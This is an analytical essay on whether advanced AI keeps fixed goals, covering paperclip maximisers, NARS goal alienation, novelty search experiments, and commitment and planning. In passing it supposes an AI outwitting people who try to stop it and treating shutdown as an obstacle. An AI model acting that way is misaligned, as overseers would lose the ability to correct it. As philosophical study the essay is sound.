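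The most direct reply is Eli's *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*. "Crit rats" are critical rationalists, who share Popper's and Deutsch's theory of knowledge. Eli accepts much of their view, including that an AGI's goals will be ideas stored in memory like any others and will change over time. An AGI may even be able to change its goals more easily than a human, because it can edit its own code. But Eli argues that an agent can only criticise a goal by the standards of other goals it already has.

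Eli imagines a student deciding whether to become a doctor. The student might ask whether medicine would make him happy, how many lives he would save, what doctors earn or whether he only wants to please his parents. With each question, he judges the goal by something else he cares about. If someone tells him to spend his life painting things orange because this would put more orange things in the world, the reasoning is valid, but it doesn't persuade him because he doesn't care how many orange things there are. If he then asks why he cares about money or saving lives, he again has to appeal to other things he cares about. Eventually he reaches either goals he holds for their own sake or a circle of goals that support one another, which Eli thinks works much like a single final goal.

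Criticism can also show that a goal rests on a mistake. An eighteenth-century chemist might have devoted her life to isolating phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape from burning things. Once she learned that it didn't exist, she would give up the aim, and she wouldn't need a rival goal to see that she was wrong. But she would have to choose a new project by what else she cared about, such as understanding fire or being famous. So Eli's point holds for the goals an agent adopts, even if it doesn't hold for every goal an agent drops.

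Eli's argument also doesn't imply that final goals are permanent. Suppose an agent begins with the goals of knowledge and honour. Honour gives it a reason to take up justice. It later comes to value justice for its own sake, and gives up honour for reasons of justice. Justice and other newer goals may then lead it to give up knowledge too. Every step would satisfy Eli's rule, but neither original goal would be left. Eli isn't sure whether any consistent arrangement would lead an agent to abandon all the goals it started with. The example suggests how this could happen to an agent that has several goals and lets new ones count as reasons in their own right.

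An agent with only one goal, however, has nothing else by which to judge that goal. Eli imagines a paperclip maximiser that is fully creative in Deutsch's sense. It does good science and regularly thinks up new goals, but adopts one only if it expects that doing so would lead to more paperclips. Like the malaria doctor, it can form new problems indefinitely. Deutsch's chess programs play well because they cannot consider most ideas, whereas this machine can consider any idea and is selective only about which goals it adopts.

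Eli adds that critical rationalists have to admit that such a machine is possible, because they believe that a universal computer can run any program. But it follows only that a computer could run the program if the program exists, and the dispute is about whether one program can be both fully creative and devoted to a single goal. Still, Eli has described what the machine would do at each step, and nothing in the description looks contradictory, so those who think the machine is impossible need to say which step would fail.

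Deutsch claims that a single-minded agent would be less creative. He writes that the more a person's creativity is forced into one "monomaniacal channel", the worse it copes with unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is human prehistory, when for hundreds of thousands of years people could think but hardly ever improved anything. He attributes this to cultures that trained children to dread new ideas. If he is right, this shows what happens when people can't consider new ideas, but Eli's paperclip maximiser can consider them. The AI researcher Kenneth Stanley's experiments on search without an objective are more relevant to whether a fixed aim hinders discovery.

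### Goals that outlive their purpose

Eli's paperclip maximiser has to keep every other goal subordinate to paperclips. Wang doubts that a system with limited time and memory could do this. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), he defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. He has built this idea into NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, and his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes how NARS handles goals.

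NARS begins with original goals, which people give it, and uses its beliefs to derive further goals from them. Suppose the chemist worked in the same way. She wants oddly shaped flasks and believes she could make them by blowing glass, so she derives the goal of blowing glass. She counts this goal as a reason to blow glass and adds it to her other reasons for and against. She doesn't act on it immediately, because blowing glass might interfere with something more important.

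NARS sums up such reasons in two numbers. The frequency *f* is the share of the evidence that favours the goal, and the confidence *c* reflects how much evidence there is. They combine into an overall desirability:

*d* = *c* × (*f* − 0.5) + 0.5

NARS pursues the goal if *d* exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the chemist's reasons favour glassblowing with *f* = 0.9. At first she has little evidence, so *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7, and she does nothing. Later she learns that glassware sells well and makes good presents. This raises her confidence to 0.9 and *d* to 0.86, so she buys a torch.

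Then she gives up chemistry and no longer needs flasks. A conventional computer program would stop here, because a subroutine ends when the program that called it ends. But NARS doesn't keep a permanent record of which goal came from which, and it treats a derived goal as independent once it exists, so the chemist keeps blowing glass. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this "functional autonomy" when he observed it in people. Wang calls the whole process by which a means becomes an end "goal alienation". The new end may have nothing to do with the original goal, or may even obstruct it. The chemist might also spend so much on glass that she can't afford the cello lessons she wants.

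Wang gives several reasons for building a system this way. Remembering where every goal came from and checking this each time would take too much memory and time. A derived goal may also turn out to serve other goals, or the original goal may return. And a system with incomplete knowledge can't be sure whether a derived goal is still worth pursuing. Wang thinks people benefit from goal alienation too. They enjoy music and games for their own sake, whatever purpose these once served, and many of the highest achievers in science and sport care more about the activity than about money or fame.

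Wang considers a safeguard that would let a system derive only goals that it can prove to be consistent with its original ones. He replies that such a system would be like a conventional computer, which only does what people literally ask of it, and concludes that banning goal alienation would mean banning intelligence. But an agent could take a middle course between demanding proof and forgetting where a goal came from. The chemist could ask herself once a month whether glassblowing still serves anything she cares about. She would sometimes get the answer wrong, but she would need only a short list of final goals and her current beliefs, not a complete record of her past reasoning. Wang makes a good case that a limited agent will sometimes pursue goals that no longer serve their purpose, but he doesn't show that it must lose its original goals or that it could never bring the others back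 into line with them. Eli mentions in a footnote that the paperclip maximiser's instrumental goals might take on "a life of their own" but treats this as a side issue. Whether that happens would also depend on how often and how well the machine checks them.

NARS also differs from the fixed-goal picture by starting with several independent goals. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang (2012) argues that any AGI should have several separately specified goals, some precise and fully achievable and others vague and only partly achievable. These goals compete for the system's time, and over the years they may but need not settle into a fairly stable set that amounts to its personality.

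NARS also depends on the link from goal to action at every point, from the belief that leads the chemist to consider glassblowing to the threshold that determines whether they buy a torch. It is a more explicit design than anything in Deutsch or in Weinbaum and Veitas for an agent whose goals change while its way of turning them into action stays the same.

### Whether a paperclip maximiser is intelligent

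Goertzel says that no open-ended intelligence would try to cover the universe with paperclips, because succeeding would destroy it as an individual and leave it nothing further to become. If someone did build a paperclip maximiser, he says, we should regard it as "a rogue physical process analogous to an atom bomb" rather than a general intelligence.

People may define "intelligence" in a way that excludes paperclip maximisers, but the definition doesn't make such a machine any less capable. It could still do science, make plans and outwit people who tried to stop it. Something can also be dangerous without being intelligent, as atom bombs are. Goertzel defined open-ended intelligence by the drives to survive and grow for their own sake, so the observation that a paperclip maximiser would destroy itself excludes it only from the class of systems with those drives. Even a machine that cares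 only about paperclips might preserve itself for a very long time if that let it make more of them.

Weinbaum and Veitas are less strict than Goertzel. They call their account of intelligence "complementary" to the usual one, and they find some limited intelligence even in rivers and galaxies, so they could hardly deny that a machine that does physics has some too. Wang describes intelligence as value neutral, meaning that a system's values depend on its original goals and its experience rather than on how intelligent it is. His theory allows an intelligent system to start with the goal of making paperclips, but predicts that it would in time acquire other goals that might displace that one. This prediction, unlike a definition, could turn out to be false.

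Goertzel also suggests that if the universe tends to produce more and more open-ended intelligence, this tendency will act like an immune system against paperclip maximisers. In his 2026 debate with Shapira, he predicted that any attempt to confine a very capable AI to a fixed function would fail, because someone would eventually connect it to something else and the combined system would start to grow and evolve. If these predictions are true, they matter much more than the definition. But he doesn't establish that the universe has the tendency the first one depends on, and he says in the same post that he hasn't spelled out the arguments for some of his conclusions. The prediction about connected systems is more plausible, given how freely people link pieces of software together. Even if it is right, though, the combined system might not arise before a single-minded one had done serious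 damage.

### The debate between Goertzel and Shapira

In that debate, Shapira predicted what he called a Moore's law for goal achievement. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Shapira expects a similarly rapid rise in how effectively the best agents can achieve the outcomes they choose, even when other agents or the weather get in the way. He thinks this growth is more dangerous than growth in computing power because powerful agents share one world, where one may succeed only if another fails, while computers can become faster without affecting each other.

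Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". He expects even an early superintelligence to find the notion of achieving goals rather silly. He thinks people who imagine it optimising functions or accumulating resources are projecting passing features of human life onto a very different kind of system. When Shapira asked how he would define intelligence, Goertzel mentioned both Legg and Hutter's definition and Weinbaum's theory. He said the two don't fundamentally contradict each other, because a complex system that maintains and transforms itself in a complex world will face many challenges and so achieve many complex goals along the way.

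Shapira asked whether this meant that future systems would get exponentially better by his measure, even though Goertzel didn't think it captured what was important about them. Goertzel said they would, and compared this to his ability to beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at any playground game. He could outrun all of them at freeze tag, but that is a poor summary of what he has done with his life.

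The comparison supports Goertzel's claim that achieving goals may not be what matters most to a superintelligence, but it doesn't address Shapira's worry about what such a system could do to everyone else. The children are safe because their father is fond of them and wants nothing they have, and neither follows from his having more interesting things to do than play tag. Goertzel seems to see this, since he also said in the debate that he would want to build compassion into an AGI's goals from the beginning. He hopes this compassion would survive the system's later changes, and he develops the idea in his work on metagoals, which are goals about one's own goals.

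Goertzel's concession also narrows the disagreement about the link from goal to action. A system that achieves complex goals along the way needs a working link while it pursues each one, and enough commitment to finish, unless it is just lucky. He can accept this and still say that nobody will be able to predict which goals the system will have next.

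## Progress without a set objective

Deutsch's claim that a single aim makes a mind less inventive is hard to test on people, but Stanley and his colleague Joel Lehman tested a similar idea on computer programs. Some programs searched for the solution to a problem by scoring each attempt on how close it came. Others ignored how close they came and looked for anything new. On some problems, the programs that looked for anything new found the solution far more often.

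### Steps that don't resemble the goal

An objective is deceptive when getting closer to it by the obvious measure leads to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart, so you first have to push them together to escape. A program that scored each move by how far apart it brought the fingers would never try pushing them together.

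Lehman and Stanley think ambitious objectives are especially likely to be deceptive, because the early steps ("stepping stones") towards a distant result seldom resemble it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) gives the example of humans' flatworm ancestors, which someone breeding animals for intelligence would have had no reason to pick.

Their other example is Picbreeder, a website Stanley and his students built in 2007. Visitors pick a picture they like and the program produces variations on it, which other visitors can develop further. Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes how Stanley once picked a picture of something like an alien face and, several generations later, had a racing car. Visitors have also bred butterflies and human faces, mostly from pictures that looked nothing like them. Those who set out to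 make a particular kind of picture were often frustrated. When researchers gave the same algorithm a finished picture as its objective, it could not effectively breed that picture again.

The Picbreeder result is good evidence that stepping stones can be hard to recognise. But Picbreeder's visitors would have been pleased with any striking picture, and finding any one of these is much easier than finding a picture of a car. A fairer test would give both methods the same target.

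### The novelty search algorithm

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, makes that comparison possible. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses how to describe behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the description might be the point where it ends up.
2. The program creates a population of candidates, such as robot controllers, runs each one and records its behaviour.
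3. It compares each behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours. The further a candidate is from its nearest neighbours, the higher its score.
4. If a score passes a set threshold, the program adds that behaviour to the archive, which discourages later candidates from repeating it.
5. The highest scorers produce the next generation, with small random changes, and the program returns to step 2.

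The score for a behaviour *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*)

Here *μᵢ* is the *i*th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over all *k* neighbours. In the maze experiments, "dist" was the square of the distance between two end points. Suppose *k* is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded corner, 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours, scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 4.7. One that stops in an empty corridor, 10, 11 and 12 units from its nearest neighbours, scores (100 + 121 + 144)/3 = 121.7. The second robot scores higher even if it is further from the exit. The program checks whether any robot has reached the exit, but only to determine when to stop.

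Lehman and Stanley use the example of a two-legged robot learning to walk to explain why searching without a set objective needn't lead to endless wandering. At first the robot can score well by falling over in new ways. Once it has tried the simple ways of falling, it can do something new only by staying upright for a while, and eventually by walking.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed the rough direction of the exit. It had a fixed time to reach the exit. An existing program called NEAT evolved the networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections.

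One version of NEAT scored robots by the straight-line distance between their end points and the exit. Another scored them by the novelty of their end points, and a third scored them at random. All other settings were the same. Both mazes had dead ends that brought a robot close to the exit, and in the hard maze a robot had to move well away from the exit before reaching it. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that solved the maze.

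| Maze | Novelty search | Objective search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials, while objective search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, choosing robots by their progress towards the exit worked no better than choosing them at random. Novelty search also bred better two-legged walkers, which travelled an average of 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres for those bred by objective search.

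The last row of the table shows how much novelty search relied on the maze's walls. With two of them gone, a robot could always reach a new place by wandering across the empty ground outside, so learning to get through the maze no longer gave it an advantage. Novelty search also depended on how behaviour was described. When Lehman and Stanley described a robot only by its final distance from the exit, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. That description doesn't distinguish a robot in a dead end near the exit from one at the same distance on the right path.

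Objective search failed because straight-line distance was a poor measure of progress. If the score had been the distance left to walk along the corridors, the dead ends would not have misled it. Lehman and Stanley could fairly reply that this score requires a map of the maze, and that nobody has the equivalent for an ambitious problem. Even so, the experiment is evidence against trusting a poor measure of progress, not against wanting to reach the exit, since someone who wants to reach it and has no map can decide to explore.

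Novelty search also has limits. When Lehman and Stanley tested it on 360 randomly generated mazes, it again solved more than objective search, but every method did worse as the mazes got harder. None reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps. They took this as tentative evidence that some specific, ambitious goals may be unreachable from a random start by any method.

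### Novel and learnable

A machine that prints random numbers produces novelty forever, but nobody would call it creative. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, exclude it with a definition that refers to an observer. The observer watches a system produce a series of things, which they call artifacts, and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the error when the observer uses everything up to time *t* to predict the artifact at a later time *T*, and let E be the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

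- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* after it, there is a still later time *T′* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In an open-ended series, there is always a later item that is harder to predict (novelty), but having seen more of the series always helps the observer predict it (learnability). A television showing random static fails on novelty once the observer has learned the pattern of the noise, because only chance remains. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails on learnability, because having seen the earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next. Hughes and colleagues account for interestingness by letting the observer decide which features are worth predicting.

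The definition fits the chemist's changing goals fairly well. As she moved from explosions to reaction rates to research, each new goal was hard to foresee but made sense given the earlier ones. If she picked a new goal at random every hour, her goals would be like the changing channels on the television.

However, the definition doesn't require goals to change. One of the main examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Its goal was always to win at Go, but during training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who could learn from them and still lose to the next version. Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, but even if they are right, it might be open-ended with a fixed goal, as AlphaGo was.

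Other researchers treat goals as a means of staying open-ended. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines a process as open-ended if it keeps producing things an observer finds new. The paper then concentrates on agents that keep adding goals and learn the skills to achieve each one. These agents have no final goal, but at any moment they are pursuing a specific one.

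### Stepping stones in recent AI systems

Recent systems combine the archive of stepping stones with tests of performance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system keeps earlier versions because one that looks unremarkable now may lead to an improvement much later. The agents cannot change the rules for maintaining this archive or for choosing which version to modify next. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor whose agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes.

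Novelty can also be a useful means to a fixed goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to make other models less inclined to flatter users or seek power. In some runs, the agents had the same objective but could try an idea only if a separate model judged it surprising enough. With this filter, they did better on flattery and equally well on power seeking.

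Seeking novelty alone often produces little progress. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) examined 92 attempts at machine-learning problems that ranked in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for impact. The agents had found an unusual approach and kept refining it, with no signal that it had reached its limit and no mechanism for returning to exploration. An explorer needs a way to decide when to persist and when to move on, which a preference for novelty doesn't provide.

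### Stanley's debate with Shapira

Stanley believes his conclusions about search also apply to superintelligence. He defended this view against Shapira in Doom Debates' *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead* (2025). His main examples of open-ended processes were evolution and human civilisation, both of which have produced extraordinary things without working towards a final goal.

Shapira suggested that evolution has an objective, since organisms that survive and reproduce pass on their genes. If a patch of skin is sensitive to light, mutations that make it more sensitive can spread, so eyes improve step by step. Stanley agreed that such optimisation happens on a small scale but denied that it explains the variety of life. He uses "objective" for a target not yet reached. The first cell already survived and reproduced, so he regards survival and reproduction as a constraint that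 every lineage must keep meeting.

A constraint only rules options out, while an objective ranks the options that are left. But natural selection does both, because among organisms that manage to reproduce, those with more surviving offspring leave more descendants. Stanley is more convincing when he says that reproductive success doesn't explain why evolution produced anything as elaborate as a human, given that bacteria reproduce much faster.

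Shapira expects a superintelligence to have goals, but Stanley expects it to have interests. Unlike a goal, an interest suggests what to explore next without specifying where to end up. Shapira asked whether a superintelligence that became interested in going to Pluto might enslave humanity to get there. Stanley replied that it would have many other interests, and that taking extreme measures for one would mean sacrificing too much of the others.

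This reply works for measures that serve only one interest. But energy and raw materials would serve nearly every interest, so a mind with many interests has more reason to gather them. Stanley rejected the idea that a superintelligence would converge on such goal-directed behaviour. But he didn't claim that it would be safe, and said that open-endedness brings its own dangers. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) similarly warns that nobody can predict what open-ended systems will produce, and that their creativity trades off against human control.

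Stanley and Shapira disagreed most clearly about foresight. Stanley thought that people who devoted themselves to building an electronic computer in 1844, a century before the first ones appeared, would have failed. The first computers needed vacuum tubes, which came from people investigating curious electrical effects without any thought of computing. Shapira attributed the failure to a lack of intelligence and thought that a superintelligence could have worked out a design that didn't need the tubes. Stanley answered that even a superintelligence would have to test its hypotheses. He thought its guesses would be better than ours, but that it could foresee the next steps only when it was close to them.

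History partly supports both Stanley and Shapira. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer by 1844, so at least one person could foresee such a machine, but he never managed to build it. Stanley is surely right that thought can't replace every experiment. But a much better thinker might need far fewer experiments than we did, and Shapira's argument depends on how many it could skip.

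Even if Stanley is right about foresight, a superintelligence could still have a fixed final goal. Eli's paperclip maximiser would know that it couldn't foresee which discoveries would matter, so it would have a good reason to investigate anything promising. It might look just like Stanley's curious explorer for a long time, but the difference would show once a discovery gave it the chance to make a great many paperclips.

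### The process and the agents inside it

Evolution can do without a goal because it makes an enormous number of attempts and keeps whatever reproduces. Novelty search needs far fewer, but on the hard maze it still took about 35,000 trials on average when it succeeded. An agent working in a laboratory can't make 35,000 careless attempts at each experiment. It has to choose an experiment, set it up properly and finish it.

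Technology and mathematics have no final goal, but the people who advance them have goals of their own. Lehman and Stanley attribute progress in these fields partly to many different and conflicting individual objectives. The people who studied the electrical effects behind vacuum tubes were not trying to build a computer, but they still had to pump the air out of a glass tube and seal it.

The same holds when someone abandons an objective. Stanley joined Lila Sciences in 2025 to apply open-ended search to laboratory science. According to the company, Thomas Sheppard, a researcher on his team, once worked as an intern for a maker of synthetic diamonds. He was supposed to discard poor-quality batches, but one looked so odd that he kept analysing it, and the diamonds turned out to be exactly what the diamond maker needed. He had dropped his employer's objective for that batch and instead tried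 to find out what the crystals were like. Sheppard's colleague David D'Ambrosio says that a "grounded goal" helps focus the team's research, because real experiments expose assumptions that hold only in toy problems.

Weinbaum and Veitas might object that a mind is itself a process like evolution, with many half-formed tendencies competing inside it. Even if so, the chemist can't heat the water bath and let it cool at the same time, and she will learn the reaction rate only if one tendency controls her actions until she has taken the measurement. The successes of evolution and novelty search therefore show that a long series of discoveries doesn't need one lasting goal, but the agents who make the discoveries may still need commitment and a working link from goal to action.

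### Whether novelty is a goal

One could still say that novelty search has an objective, which is to find something new. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) describes the method's goal as maximising the novelty score. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) likewise call a broad form of exploration a "necessary objective" of open-ended learning.

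Lehman and Stanley's 2011 answer is that researchers in their field use "objective" to mean a description of where a search should go. Novelty doesn't favour any particular place. It depends on where the search has already been, so it changes constantly, and it has little to do with the problem the experimenter wants to solve. Lehman and Stanley expect the argument over the word to continue, but they think that calling novelty an objective too hides an important difference and helps explain why researchers neglected searches like theirs for so long.

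Both versions of the program have a goal, though the kind of goal differs in an important way. One selects robots for novelty as strictly as the other selects them for closeness to the exit. The rule for scoring novelty never changes, but different places score well over time. A corridor that earns a high score in the first generation earns almost nothing once the archive is full of robots that stopped there.

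Novelty search therefore has a stable goal at one level of description and constantly changing targets at another, much like Goertzel's open-ended intelligence, which always aims to transcend itself. An observer who knows the stable goal can predict that the robots will avoid places where others have already stopped, but not where they will go.

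## The argument that coherent action needs a lasting link

To make a vacuum tube, someone had to shape the glass, mount the wires, pump out the air and seal the end, and each of these steps was useless without the others. People who think that coherent action needs a lasting link from goal to action start from cases like this. Benson-Tilsen gives a short version of their argument in a comment on nostalgebraist's post about fixed goals. If an agent has large consequences, he writes, its actions had to "add up" towards them, so they must have pointed in roughly the same direction. The full argument has four steps:

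1. An agent can achieve a large or distant result only through many actions whose effects add up.
2. Actions rarely add up like this unless something selects them for a common result.
3. The selection has to last as long as the project does.
4. Changing goals between projects removes none of these requirements.

On this argument, an agent may change its goals between projects, but during each project it needs commitment and a working link from goal to action.

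The first step is true of results that are both large and particular, such as a cathedral, but not of every large result. A dropped match can burn down a forest, and in an essay on what determines a mind's effects, Benson-Tilsen (2023) mentions that a bomb has enormous effects for its size without being a mind. One signature can end a war, but only because thousands of soldiers and officials then act on it. The second step includes the word "rarely" because an accident can sometimes achieve a goal. Davidson's frightened climber got what he wanted when his hands went slack by accident, though nobody climbs a whole mountain through such accidents.

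Benson-Tilsen compares the argument to a Dutch book, a series of bets or trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Suppose the chemist who changes goals every hour pays £5 at nine to exchange her concert ticket for a bottle of reagent, then pays £5 at ten to change it back. She has spent £10 and holds the ticket she started with. Philosophers use such cases to argue that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines this argument as it applies to AGI and suggests that how we model an AGI's decisions sometimes matters less than what goals, if any, it is likely to develop. Benson-Tilsen needs only the weaker claim that the larger an agent's consequences are, the closer its behaviour comes to serving a single utility function.

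### How far scattered effort gets

A simple model shows how much an agent loses by changing direction. The agent walks along a line, one step at a time. Every *L* steps, it picks left or right at random as its goal. Its link from goal to action is perfect, since it always steps in the direction it has picked.

After *N* steps, the agent has walked *N*/*L* stretches, each *L* steps to the left or right. Because the directions are independent, the average squared distance from the start is (*N*/*L*) × *L*² = *NL*. The root-mean-square distance, a measure of typical distance, is therefore √(*NL*). The table shows this distance after 100 steps and the chance that all 100 steps were to the right.

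| Steps between changes of goal | Typical distance from the start | Chance of ending 100 steps to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 25 | 50 | 1 in 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 in 2 |

The agent that picks a new direction at every step works as hard as the others but mostly undoes its own progress. It would need 10,000 steps to get as far as the steadiest agent gets in 100.

An agent whose goals change gradually does much better. Suppose it walks across a field and turns 10 degrees to the left or right at random after every step. After 100 steps, it will typically be about 80 steps from where it started, compared with 10 if it had chosen a completely new direction each time. This helps the open-ended theorists, since many of the changes they describe are gradual, like the chemist's progress from explosions to reaction rates. But the walker probably won't reach the tree it was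 first heading for. An agent whose goals change gradually can still have large effects, but to achieve a particular distant result it needs a goal that lasts until it gets there.

Suppose a project takes 100 steps and fails if the agent's goal changes along the way. If the goal has a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step, the probability that it stays the same throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the probability rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. Even at this lower rate, the probability for a project of 1,000 steps is only about 0.37, so longer projects need goals that are less likely to change at each step.

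These figures hold only if every change of goal ends the project. If half the changes leave the agent with enough reason to finish, the probability at the 1 per cent rate rises from 0.37 to 0.61. An agent that doesn't mind which project it completes does better still, because it can start a new 100-step project whenever its goal changes. At the 1 per cent rate, it will complete one after about 173 steps on average, but at a 10 per cent rate the average is about 376,000 steps. An open-ended agent can therefore change its goals fairly often and still finish long projects, but if it changes them too often it will finish almost none.

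### Obstacles and wanting

The walker never meets an obstacle, but real projects run into broken equipment and unexpected results. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, the AI researcher Nate Soares bases his version of the argument on such obstacles. He says that an AI "wants" a result if it keeps reorienting towards it whatever gets in the way, and he makes no claim about what the AI feels. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

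Soares thinks that being good at long tasks and wanting things in this sense are nearly the same thing. An agent that switched to a new target at every obstacle wouldn't reliably reach the targets it started with. But he thinks the lasting target need not be the one its designers chose. For example, people's desires for food, warmth and admiration once led them to have many children, but those desires persisted after people invented birth control.

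In a comment quoted in the discussion of his post, Soares argues that a complete plan made in advance, which might let an agent manage without wanting anything, would be too big. A biologist would have to write down what to do after every possible result of her first experiment, then after every possible result of the next. If each experiment could turn out in ten ways, a plan covering eight experiments would have 100 million branches. She would also have to work out what she would think about discoveries that never happen. It's far easier to look at each result as it comes and then decide what to do.

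The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system can be good at finding ways to get X without wanting X. A system that takes its goal as an input can find ways to get Y equally well when someone asks for Y, so whoever asks controls the goal. Another commenter added that a person could ask the system, at each moment, which action would do the most for X.

These objections are good reasons to doubt that skill at long tasks gives a system a permanent goal of its own. But someone still has to keep asking for X until the project is finished. If a client asks for a bridge on Monday and switches to a tunnel on Tuesday, neither gets finished. In his essay on the telophore, Benson-Tilsen makes the related point that if a mind lets a human modify it at will, the structure that carries out its goal includes the human as well as the mind.

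The same applies to a training method from the discussion, in which a person rates each hour of an AI's work on a six-month project by how well it seems to serve the final result. The AI might care only about its next rating. If the project succeeds, it is partly because the rater kept the long-term goal throughout.

Christiano also complained that arguments about AI risk switch between two meanings of "want". A system that pursues whatever goal its prompt specifies wants things in Soares's sense, but it needn't resist a change to that prompt. Soares expects a system that is good at overcoming obstacles to treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. But the ability to finish long tasks doesn't by itself imply that an agent will protect its goals.

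### Plans and reconsideration

Even an agent whose goal never changes can fail to finish a project if it keeps reconsidering how to do it. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) developed a theory of intentions as parts of larger plans, which people leave incomplete and fill in as they go. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he argues that people form intentions about the future, rather than waiting to do whatever seems best at the time, because deliberation takes time and because they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later actions.

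Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, which gives him the problem of how to get to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine and narrows his options to a cab or a bus. This planning works only if he doesn't keep wondering whether to fly home on Sunday at all.

Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what one now knows. Bratman thinks this comparison ignores the time and effort that reconsidering takes. Suppose that in week three the chemist hears of a method that would save her four days, but working out how to use it and rearranging her plans would take five days. She would choose the new method if she were starting from scratch, but now it's reasonable for her to carry on with the old one.

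She can't do this calculation for every piece of news, because that would use up the time she is trying to save. Bratman says people rely mostly on habits, which determine what makes them stop and think. These habits are reasonable if they serve the person's desires well enough in the long run. But he thinks she should change course when that would obviously be better, unless she has a reason to distrust her judgement.

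Some philosophers think commitments should be stronger than this. In a puzzle from Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you really intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill but not kill you. You receive the money in the morning, so by the afternoon you have no reason left to drink. Edward McClennen thinks you should be the kind of agent who drinks anyway, because only such an agent gets the money. Bratman disagrees about people who reflect on their reasons, but he suggests that McClennen's policy might suit the designers of an AI planner, who only need the system to do well overall. The argument for a lasting link requires agents to persist only while finishing is still worthwhile, so it doesn't depend on who is right.

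In Bratman's main examples, the agent's beliefs change but its basic desires stay the same. The open-ended theorists are more interested in changes of desire. Suppose the chemist loses all interest in chemistry after four weeks, with one temperature left to measure. She might still finish because a colleague is waiting for the results, or because a published paper would help her get a job that pays for cello lessons. In either case, she keeps the goal of finishing the measurements, but for a new reason.

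Her utilities can therefore change during the project, as long as finishing it still ranks above the alternatives. The goal alienation that Wang builds into NARS can likewise keep a project going after the agent's goals change.

An agent also needs to know when to stop pursuing a goal, or it could keep pursuing one it can't achieve. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define an artificial agent's commitment to its goals by the conditions under which it can drop them. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that planning has a norm of plasticity as well as one of stability.

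### Large effects without a shared goal

Small changes can add up even when nobody selects them for a common result, as happens in evolution. Suppose the walker on the line picks a new direction at every step, but a ratchet holds it in place whenever it tries to go left. After 100 attempts it will be about 50 steps to the right, although its goals change as often as before. Natural selection works rather like the ratchet, since it tends to keep helpful mutations and discard harmful ones.

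The second step of the argument is therefore wrong if it means that only a goal can make actions add up. Something has to preserve the gains, but it can be outside the agent and needn't have a goal. This is inefficient, since half the walker's steps achieve nothing. A ratchet also preserves only what counts as a gain at the time. A half-finished vacuum tube amplifies nothing, so a process that kept only immediate improvements wouldn't keep it.

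Markets coordinate people through prices. Nobody plans the bread supply of a large city, yet farmers, millers, lorry drivers and bakers get bread to the shops every morning. They don't need to share any goal beyond making a living. But each of them has to finish a job, and a baker who switched to something else in the middle of the night would have no loaves by morning.

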